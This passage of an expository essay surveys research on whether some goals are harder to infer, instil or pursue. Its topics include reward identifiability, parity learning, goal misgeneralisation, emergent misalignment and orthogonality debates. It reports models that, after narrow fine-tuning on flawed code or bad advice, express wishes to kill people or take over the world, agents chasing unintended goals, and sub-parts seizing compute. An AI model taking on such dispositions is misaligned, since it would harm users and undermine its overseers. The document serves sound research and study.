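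Suppose a friend offers Ruth a cigarette every evening, and she always takes it. She wants either to smoke or not to smoke. There are four possible planners: a rational one does what she wants, an anti-rational one does the opposite, and the other two ignore her wishes and always accept or always refuse. That makes eight pairs, and four of them fit what we see:

| Planner | What Ruth wants |
|---|---|
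| Rational | To smoke |
| Anti-rational | Not to smoke |
| Always accepts | To smoke |
| Always accepts | Not to smoke |

Ruth wants to smoke in two of these pairs and wants not to in the other two. If we start with no opinion about her planner, we can't learn anything about her goal from her behaviour. The last pair is a crude description of addiction.

Watching a person for longer doesn't reveal her goal. Suppose we see her make a yes-or-no choice in each of 30 different situations. For any goal and any of the $2^{30}$ possible policies, some planner turns that goal into that policy. If we favour no planner over another, every goal has the same one-in-a-billion chance of producing the policy we saw. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also cite a result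 by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a machine does to try to help her without knowing her goal, its shortfall under some possible goal is at least half the greatest possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When too many explanations fit the evidence, the usual remedy is to prefer the simple ones, for example with a simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails because three *degenerate* pairs are always among the simplest:

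- a fully rational person who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and 0 for anything else
- a fully anti-rational person with the opposite rewards
- a person who wants nothing and just follows the policy

Each of these pairs takes only slightly more bits to describe than the policy itself. No pair can have a much shorter description than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

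Suppose a full account of when Ruth smokes takes 1,000 bits, and turning it into a degenerate pair takes another 30. Ruth actually wants to give up but lapses under stress, and to describe that we have to separate her lapses from the choices she would stand by. If this takes 100 bits beyond what we need to predict her behaviour, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pair by a factor of $2^{70}$, or about $10^{21}$. If it takes no extra bits, which description the prior favours depends on the 30 bits, and so on the choice of programming language.

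Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that the true pair needs extra information, because a precise definition of a reasonable pair would already solve the problem. But they give good reasons to expect it. A full account of someone's irrationality has to include many details. For instance, irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

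The true pair of goals and planning method also has a mirror image, in which Ruth wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans in the opposite way. Changing two signs takes very few bits, so simplicity is a poor guide to whether she wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because a person who just follows the policy takes no longer to simulate than one with the true pair.

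This difficulty affects all goals in much the same way. A wish to smoke is no easier to infer than a wish to give up, and the number of extra bits depends mostly on how messy the person's planning is. The difficulty is also only in conveying a goal, so a machine that already wants Ruth to give up smoking doesn't have to solve it before pursuing that goal.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

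Even if we know how a person plans, some ambiguity about their goal remains, but it is limited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function each kind of evidence would fail to reveal, even with unlimited data. One such change is potential-based shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out around any loop.

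| Evidence | Changes that go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Every action a perfect planner is willing to take | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The choices of a planner that makes random mistakes, but fewer when they are costly | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping that adds the same amount to every history, and changes to rewards the person can never reach |
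| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories, however short | Only changes to rewards for impossible events |

The comparisons are "noisy" because the person sometimes picks the worse option, though less often when the difference is large. This makes them more informative than perfect comparisons, because the rate of mistakes reveals how strong the preference is. In the standard model, someone picks the better option 73 per cent of the time if it is better by one unit, and 88 per cent of the time if it is better by two. A person who never made mistakes would pick the better option every time in both cases, so their choices would show only which option they preferred.

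The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. If we only want the best policy for the world in which we collected the evidence, nearly every kind of evidence that Skalse and colleagues consider is good enough, because the same actions are best under every reward function that fits it. Perfect comparisons are an exception, because they can't distinguish someone who values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 10 from someone who values them at 0, 9 and 10. If they had to choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two, the first person should gamble and the second should take the middle outcome.

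Ambiguity about a reward becomes dangerous when the world changes. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a red or a green light with equal probability, and we learn that a pull is worth 1 on average. Each light might be worth 1, or red might be worth 100 and green −98. If someone alters the lever so that green comes up 90 per cent of the time, a pull is still worth 1 in the first case but −78.2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on an action's result, the learned reward can be wrong by any amount wherever the probabilities have changed.

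Evidence from several worlds can fix this. If we also measured the value of a pull on the altered lever, we would have two equations and could solve for the two rewards. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that evidence from sufficiently different environments is enough to infer a reward function that transfers to new ones, even if the evidence doesn't identify the reward completely. Ruth's case is worse because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, an observer who doesn't know how she plans could watch her in every possible world and still not know what she wants.

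Shaping is undetectable in the same way for every goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that data on behaviour cannot reveal it, however rich the data are, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general worlds, including continuous ones.

The goal's content does matter, however, when the demonstrations come from a perfect planner, because the planner reveals little about states it has no reason to visit. Suppose the paperclip workshop from earlier starts out empty. An agent that wants it to stay empty never orders wire, so we never see what it would do with a full stock. For all we can tell, it might enjoy making clips but hate paying for wire. An agent that wants paperclips keeps moving between empty and full, and shows what it does in both states. Its goal is easier to infer, but only because pursuing it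 happens to involve visiting more states.

### Easy and hard sets of goals

How much evidence a learner needs also depends on which other goals it has to rule out. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies a system that must choose good answers to prompts, knowing only that the right reward function belongs to some set. The set's *alignment dimension* is, roughly, the largest number of pairs of answers for which the set contains every possible pattern of preferences. If this number has no limit, the system can't learn to choose reliably, because past examples don't help it with new pairs and it picks the worse answer half the time.

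Suppose a system is trying to infer the goal of a reader who prefers longer answers. If the only alternative is a preference for shorter ones, a single comparison is enough. But if the reader might have a separate, unrelated preference about each of a million pairs, the system has to ask about nearly all of them, even though the true goal is the same. So the difficulty depends on the set of candidate goals, not on the goal itself. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), which examines how many imperfect stand-ins for a goal a learner must see, similarly finds that any guarantee depends on how the whole family of stand-ins represents the goal.

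### Tasks that no reward function expresses

So far we have assumed that the goal is a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and what happens next. Some tasks can't be expressed this way. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only rewards. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, each of which should score higher than every unacceptable one.

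Suppose a robot passes gate A and then gate B every night, and Alice wants it to lock exactly one of them. Let $a_L$ and $a_O$ be the rewards for locking gate A and for leaving it open, and $b_L$ and $b_O$ the rewards for gate B. The two acceptable policies earn $a_L+b_O$ and $a_O+b_L$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $a_L+b_L$ and $a_O+b_O$. But

$$(a_L+b_O)+(a_O+b_L)=(a_L+b_L)+(a_O+b_O),$$

so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones. The rewards treat each gate separately, while the task depends on how the two choices fit together. Another example from Abel and colleagues is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do.

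These tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting rewards could express only some of the sets. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A designer can find out in polynomial time whether a suitable reward function exists, and obtain one if it does. A version of this problem in which rewards can take only a limited number of values is NP-hard. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which rewards can express tasks in three classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve attitudes to risk.

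The difficulty here clearly depends on the goal's content, but it lies in expressing the goal in one particular format. The robot can carry out the task by locking gate A and leaving gate B open, and Alice can get that behaviour by rewarding exactly those two actions. But she can't convey that locking B and leaving A open would be just as good unless the robot's state records whether it locked gate A. A full record of 20 gates multiplies the number of states by about a million, but many tasks need much less memory. For example, one bit is enough to track whether the number of locked gates is odd.

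### The cost of reaching agreement

People and machines can also talk to each other, but how much would they have to say to reach agreement? Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two rational people who start with the same beliefs, and who know each other's current estimates of something, can't disagree about it. Aaronson later bounded how many messages they need to come close to agreement. To study this question for people and machines, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extended the analysis to many agents, many objectives and different starting beliefs.

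The revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), has $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every one of up to $D$ possible states. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each expected score are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. In the worst case, any method needs at least about

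$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, ignoring a constant factor, even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. For a natural class of methods, in which each bit changes beliefs only moderately, the minimum is about $MN^2(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$, where $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. But the first bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. For one person and one machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound for a million objectives is about 27 million bits, or 3 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. It becomes prohibitively large only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own. That would mean human values follow no pattern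 at all, and the theorem gives no reason to believe this.

The bounds for agents with limited computing power are more alarming. Nayebi calculates that two such agents with a single objective and very loose standards could need more steps to agree than there are atoms in the universe. This is an upper limit for one method, and a better method might need far fewer steps. There is also a lower bound for methods that learn about other agents' beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a state with probability $e^{-D}$, they need about $e^D$ samples to notice. With $D = 100$, that is more than $10^{43}$ samples. However, a state that rare hardly affects the average of a score between 0 and 1, so the agents could overlook it and still agree on the average. The problem is serious if the objective depends specifically on rare disasters, which Nayebi's framework also allows.

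Agreeing about an objective is different from adopting it. Nayebi's agents agree when they have similar estimates of how well things are going by a given standard. A machine could agree with us to three decimal places about how much people are suffering and not care. The bounds therefore measure part of the effort needed to convey a goal, and they don't apply to an agent that pursues a goal by itself. They do depend on the goal's content, because a goal with many unrelated parts takes more effort to discuss than a goal with few.

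Later work suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the method of communication or from the agents. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that Aumann-style exchanges can use arbitrarily many bits on problems that other methods can solve with few. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) derives a minimum that grows with the gap between the human's capacity and the machine's. In that model, a more capable machine is harder to align even if the goal stays the same.

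### What it costs to assume more

The obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that we know something about how people plan. We can assume that Ruth is roughly rational and that her mistakes are random. Skalse and colleagues' results then apply, and the remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless.

However, the machine can become confident in a wrong answer. Suppose Ruth accepts a cigarette on 28 evenings out of 30. Under the standard model of noisy choice, these odds of 14 to 1 mean that she prefers smoking by about 2.6 units. If she keeps accepting at the same rate, more evidence only makes the machine more confident of this. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also by Skalse and Abate, says it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and investigates how wrong they can be before they distort the inferred goal. People can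 also act on false beliefs, so *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's picture of the world as another unknown and examines what the agent might do in new conditions, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain.

We could also ask Ruth, who would tell us that she wants to give up. This is much better evidence than her smoking, but only because we assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Speech is formally another kind of action, and an anti-rational Ruth would say the opposite of what she wanted. The assumption is usually reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

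A third approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. Her cards are very strong, but Bob is playing as if his were stronger. If she calls because her cards suggest she will win, she wants the money, but if she calls because Bob's confidence suggests she will lose, she wants to flatter him. Since the action is the same in both cases, we need to know her reasoning to tell which goal she has. To use this method on a brain or a neural network, however, we would have to know what its internal signals mean.

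Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises *normative assumptions* and argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. A machine might be able to learn these assumptions from human writing, which is full of judgements about lapses, regrets and real wishes. A model trained on that writing might then need only a short reference to what Ruth would want by ordinary human standards. Somebody would still have to choose those standards, because the observations don't determine them, and the same knowledge would be just as useful to a machine whose goal was to keep Ruth smoking.

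## Which goals neural networks learn most easily

A designer who knew exactly what Ruth wanted would still have to give a machine that goal. With today's AI systems, that means training a neural network by gradient descent, which instils some goals far more easily than others.

### A reward that gives no hints

Suppose an agent sees a panel of 50 lights, each on or off at random, and presses one of two buttons. Only three of the lights matter, and the agent doesn't know which. The left button earns a reward if an odd number of those three are on, and the right button does otherwise, so the reward depends on the parity of the three lights. An agent that knew which lights to watch could follow this rule perfectly.

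Gradient descent improves a network by small steps, but this reward provides very little feedback on partial progress. An agent that has found two of the three lights and goes by their parity will press the wrong button whenever the third light is on. That happens half the time, so the agent does no better than pressing at random. If the reward followed the majority of the three lights instead, an agent that watched just one of them would be right 75 per cent of the time, and could improve by adding the others.

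*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this for the $2^d$ possible parity rules on $d$ lights. At any fixed setting of the network's parameters, the variance of the gradient across these rules is at most $G^2/2^d$, where $G$ bounds how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. With 30 lights, that is less than a billionth of $G^2$. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever rule is correct, and a deeper or wider network doesn't help. In the paper's experiments, accuracy fell as lights were added, and at about 30 the network did no better than guessing.

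The task is easier if only a few lights matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on panels of up to 30 lights, of which up to four were relevant. With $n$ lights, $k$ of them relevant, the number of training steps grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to the theoretical minimum for this kind of learning. If that power is $k$ itself, then for 50 lights $n^k$ is 125,000 when three of them matter and about $10^{17}$ when ten do. Most of the networks performed no better than chance for a long time and then improved suddenly, although their parameters had been moving towards the relevant lights all along.

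Rewards are not rare in this task, as they are with the twenty-turn lock, because an agent that guesses earns one half the time. But when many lights matter, no small change in the agent's behavior would make rewards more frequent. The agent would probably keep guessing, or learn some other feature that happened to accompany the reward.

If the agent could set the lights itself, it could easily earn the same reward. Half of all settings are odd, so the agent would soon find one by chance and could repeat it forever without learning anything about parity.

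### The same target with different training

Parity is hard for gradient descent but not for every learner. Gaussian elimination can identify which lights matter from just over 50 examples, provided none contains a mistake.

Even gradient descent can succeed if the training data show the intermediate steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training sequences gave the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million sequences, the models' most probable answers were still no better than chance. Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and accuracy rose to 100 per cent after comparatively few further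 examples.

The reason is that the models had already learned to work through the bits, but did so only a quarter of the time. Out of 1,000 sampled answers, about 250 are worked answers, all correct, and 750 are guesses, of which 375 are correct by luck. Training on only the correct answers raises the share of worked answers from 25 to 40 per cent. Once that share passes a third, the model's single most likely response switches from a guess to a worked answer, so one round is enough in this idealised calculation. If only 1 per cent of the original data had shown the steps, six rounds would be enough.

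A network rewarded for computing parity correctly therefore learns almost nothing if it starts from scratch, but learns quickly if it has already seen some worked examples.

### Measuring the bias towards simplicity

A short description doesn't guarantee that networks will learn a function easily, since "Is the number of lit lights odd?" is very short but hard for them to learn. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) investigated which functions networks favour, using networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, functions that such a network could compute.

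Researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how short a compression method could make the list of its 128 outputs. With each extra bit of complexity, the number of functions roughly doubles, but the chance of getting any particular one roughly halves. These effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one.

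Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. Even the weakest bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network usually computed one of them. They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the stronger bias made far fewer mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose randomly among all the functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

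These results support Belrose and Pope's criticism of counting arguments, since the networks don't treat all functions as equally likely. They also show that the preference depends on how the designer sets up the network. It is uncertain how far this preference extends. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects that the measured bias is specific to one type of compression and can only be a starting point for explaining why networks generalise, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) leaves open whether networks favour all short programs. A function of seven bits is also very different from a goal, which a trained network might describe briefly using concepts it already has.

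### Coins, gems and keys

If two goals earn the same reward in training, the network may learn the one its trainers didn't intend. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations, including the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralisation when a substitute goal relies on simpler features than the intended one or brings more frequent rewards.

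In one maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had apparently learned to look for colour more than shape. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent often gathered them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

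But the intended goals weren't especially hard to learn. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find the coin anywhere if its position in training varied within the last fifth of the level. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and Nguyen found signs that an agent trained in the usual way doesn't represent the coin internally at all, since the coin was always next to the wall at the end and the agent could reach it without doing so.

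### Bad advice and general malice

Recent evidence comes from language models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already had safety training, and *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on a small set of answers containing code with security flaws. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't occur when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the flawed code as educational. The model seems to have responded to what the flaws implied about the assistant's intentions as well as to the flaws themselves.

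A model trained only to write bad code can learn to be bad in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, using 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, their model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

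They then tried to produce a model that was bad only at medicine. Adding good advice on other topics didn't work. The model was still broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and when they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model hardly gave any bad medical advice. They succeeded by penalising the model when its answers on other topics moved away from the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

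With both models in hand, Soligo, Turner and colleagues could compare the two solutions in three ways:

- For *efficiency*, they scaled the changes that fine-tuning had made to each model up and down, and measured the *loss*, which is lower when the model gives the training answers a higher probability. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller changes.
- For *stability*, they replaced each change $x$ with $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$, where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, 0.8 of the original change remains. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
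- They also removed the penalty from the narrow model and went on training it. It drifted back to the general solution.

Surprisingly, the generally bad model fits medical data better than one trained specifically to be bad at medicine. Readers of the post suggested that the narrow model also has to classify each question as medical or not, and is sometimes uncertain. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer, so it rises steeply when that probability is low. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 99 per cent, for a loss of 0.01 each time. If the narrow model does the same on 99 questions but mistakes the hundredth for a non-medical one and gives the bad answer only 1 per cent, its loss on that question is 4.6, and its average loss is more than five times the general model's. This is still a hypothesis, and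 it doesn't explain why a model should have a single concept that covers bad medicine, bad code and world domination. One popular guess is that human writing contains many characters who are bad in several ways at once, so the model has already learned that kind of character.

Another reader suspected that the data explained the broad misalignment, because GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, which is shorter than "be subtly harmful about medicine". But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) got broad misalignment from answers that people had written, the lowest-rated replies to chemistry questions on an internet forum. The highest-rated replies also caused some misalignment, though less, which suggests that part of the effect comes from fine-tuning itself. They also varied the learning rate during training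 to see whether another schedule would lead to a narrower solution. None of the 29 schedules mentioned in the conference abstract produced a model that fitted the training data as well and behaved better elsewhere.

### How far the finding holds up

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, giving the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described a murder. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs.

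They also found that models learn the narrow task first. On average, a model had acquired 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code before it became measurably more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. Stopping training at that point avoided the misalignment in most cases without losing much of the skill. This is compatible with the work on medical advice if a model reaches a narrow solution sooner but tends to end up at the general one after long training. "Easy to learn" can mean either that a model learns something quickly or that long training tends to lead to it, and the two can favour different behaviour.

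Small details of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and the resistance disappeared when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half the training data was ordinary conversation, only one of six fine-tuned models became significantly misaligned. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement about mixing in harmless data to differences in the tests, because longer test prompts give substantially different scores.

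*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagreed, as of November 2026, about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. The experiments also mostly score answers to short prompts. A model that writes about murder may have learned to sound like a villain without pursuing a goal across conversations, so the results are better evidence about which dispositions are easy to train than about terminal goals.

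### The price of flexibility

Training might also favour certain goals by shaping the whole network around them. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, which Belrose and Pope cite, Beren Millidge explains that an agent with a separate planner and reward function can easily take on a new goal, but that planning from scratch at every step takes a great deal of computation. Many trained agents instead learn directly which action to take, and may keep only the information that matters for the reward they trained on.

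Similarly, a driver who makes the same delivery every day can memorise the turns and stop using the map. This saves effort only while the address stays the same. Millidge expects real systems to fall somewhere between such memorisation and full flexibility.

Several readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents someone could build, not about whether an agent could switch goals while running. Millidge accepted the distinction and agreed that his subject needed another name. His argument also gives no reason to think that any particular goal is computationally demanding. For example, memorising a route to the bakery saves a driver as much effort as memorising an equally long route to the bank.

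The difficulty of learning a new goal matters to people who want to change a system's goal after training, and it probably depends on how varied the training was. One reader pointed out that large language models can already pursue most goals a person might plausibly have, because their training data come from people with all sorts of goals. Such a system needs broad knowledge of the world anyway, so pursuing another goal requires little extra learning. The same reader thought that later reinforcement learning that rewards results would preserve some of this flexibility, but perhaps not all.

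### Hard for which learner?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' theorem concerns a parity rule chosen at random, so it doesn't show that any particular rule is hard. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a standard form of gradient descent on a simple network also fails on any fixed parity of enough bits, such as the parity of all the lights. But Shoshani and Shamir note that such a result can only apply to particular learners, because a "learner" that always outputs the right rule succeeds without any data. Other researchers have designed a contrived network that gradient descent can turn into a program for Gaussian elimination.

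The same is true of the less artificial cases. CoinRun agents learn to pursue the coin if its position varies, and a language model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine if its trainers penalise changes in its behaviour on other topics. Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced such a model without the penalty by training a very small add-on to the network repeatedly on about four examples, though it gave bad advice much less often. So the evidence shows that some goals are hard to instil with a given architecture, data set and training method, but not that they are hard to instil by every method. This difficulty can still matter a great deal in practice, because most developers use similar networks and data, and train with gradient descent.

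One difficulty may not depend on the architecture. If the trainer occasionally rewards the wrong button, Gaussian elimination breaks down. Researchers believe that the number of steps needed to find $k$ relevant lights among $n$ then grows as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, whatever method the learner uses. Cryptographers have built several schemes on this assumption. If it is right, some goals are intractable to learn from imperfect feedback.

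Even so, a trainer who knew which ten of the 50 lights mattered could identify them in a 34-bit message, and any agent that could read the message could follow the rule. Without the message, a hired worker who had to work out the rule from his pay would have as much trouble as the network.

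## Whether holding some goals makes an agent less efficient

Strong orthogonality would be false if valuing a goal for its own sake made an agent worse at achieving it than someone hired to achieve it. Agents that lack useful desires seem most likely to have this problem. A paperclip maximiser has no curiosity and no love of money, so we might expect it to fall behind agents that do science or hoard resources for their own sake.

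### One more link in the chain

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* that every competent agent already does almost everything for the sake of something else. An agent that makes paperclips, for example, needs matter, so it explores space to find some. It builds probes to explore space, gathers titanium in one place to build a probe, lays rails to move the titanium, and pushes a controller upwards to lay the rails. Each step also has to avoid spoiling the later ones, so the agent can't melt down a half-built probe to make rails.

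An agent that hoards matter for its own sake needs the same chain, except for the final link that turns matter into paperclips. Almost all the thinking goes into probes, factories and rails, and neither agent has to consider its final goal while it pushes the controller. If every link took equal effort, the extra link would add 4 per cent to the effort for a chain of 25 and 0.1 per cent for a chain of 1,000, so the relative difference shrinks as plans get longer.

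Valuing a means for its own sake can be a handicap. A chess program could have one part that always protects the queen and another that always tries to control the centre, but the best programs look for the move most likely to win, and give up the queen when that helps.

Curiosity is a harder case, because its benefits are difficult to predict. Arbital argues that anyone who expects a paperclip agent to neglect electromagnetism is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. An agent that plans at least as well as we do would also see that physics is useful. This argument assumes that the agent can tell in advance which research is worthwhile, and people often can't. But an agent that can't tell could adopt a rule to investigate anything surprising, and drop the rule if it stopped leading to more paperclips.

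### Christiano's doubts

In comments on Arbital's main entry, Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's 99 per cent confidence in orthogonality was far too high, even if an agent needed to be only half as efficient as its rivals. If orthogonality failed, he expected it to fail for human values sooner than for paperclips. His main point was that nobody understands the question well, but he also sketched some ways orthogonality could fail.

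Some goals may be easier to supervise than others. A powerful agent may improve itself by retraining its own parts, and to do that it has to score what they produce. If its goal is a high reading on a sensor, it can use the reading as the score. If its goal is for real diamonds to exist, it also has to check that the reading doesn't come from a fake. Christiano suggested that such checks might take a constant fraction of an agent's resources. Someone hired to make diamonds could avoid these checks only if the alien inspected each diamond and paid at once, since the payments could then serve as the scores. If the alien paid years later, the person hired would have to do the checking too.

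Another possibility is that an agent needs a copy of its goal wherever the goal guides behaviour, not just the single copy assumed in the section on description length. Christiano pointed out that if goal content takes up only a billionth of a system's storage, parts below a certain size can't each contain the goal. A 1,000-bit goal, for example, could be stored only once in every trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. Smaller parts would have to behave in ways that suit any goal, and he wasn't sure that this was possible.

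If an agent were made of million-bit parts and each part needed its own copy of the goal, a 1,000-bit goal would take up 0.1 per cent of the system and a 20-bit goal 0.002 per cent. These shares stay constant if the agent grows by adding parts of the same size, and shrink if the parts get bigger. A short pointer, like the instructions in an envelope, would take less space, but Christiano noted that even a pointer might be longer than the simplest goals. A hireling's parts would need the same copies, so the space required depends on the goal's length and is the same for believers and hirelings.

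### How efficient is efficient enough?

Yudkowsky counted orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with equal resources, and have almost equally good technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap must close as agents become more sophisticated. The extra resources a goal requires can meet both standards in the long run if they are a shrinking share of the agent's total, but eventually fail both if that share keeps growing. The dispute is about small, constant shares, which can meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Christiano's.

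Christiano used a toy race to estimate how much a constant cost would matter. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck typically doubles or halves a project's productivity, and one project is also 5 per cent less productive because of its goal. In Christiano's model the logarithm of each project's productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\ln 2$, so the difference between the two has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\ln 2$. The handicapped project's chance of winning is

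$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)=\Phi(-0.052)\approx 0.48,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $x$.

Christiano added that the handicap matters more with more competitors or over a longer period, as luck averages out. With ten projects, the handicap lowers a project's chance of winning from 10 per cent to about 8.9 per cent. The table shows the handicapped project's chance against a single rival if each project's luck is the average of many independent draws.

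| Loss of productivity | One draw | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.96% | 49.6% | 46% |
| 5% | 48% | 30% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 24% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A 5 per cent handicap therefore has little effect on a short race but decides the outcome of a very long one. Christiano combined the model with his other views and estimated the overall loss at tenths of a per cent, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic. He worried more about careless estimates, because people can easily convince themselves that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent. A standard that requires the gap to vanish makes such mistakes harder to overlook.

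Yudkowsky considers an agent that wants people to flourish and has to compute 5 per cent more because it checks that none of its own processes is sentient. It could avoid the extra work by building assistants that only hoard resources, but they would never give the resources back. The agent therefore serves its own goal better by doing the extra computation. This explains why it would keep its goal, but it would still be at a disadvantage against a rival that had nothing to check.

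### Parts that work for themselves

Christiano's remaining suggestion concerns the many parts of a large agent that search, plan and learn. Some may find ways to gain more memory and computing time whether or not this helps the agent as a whole. AI safety researchers call such parts *optimisation daemons*. If suppressing them takes constant effort, an agent that doesn't care what goals its parts pursue could save that effort.

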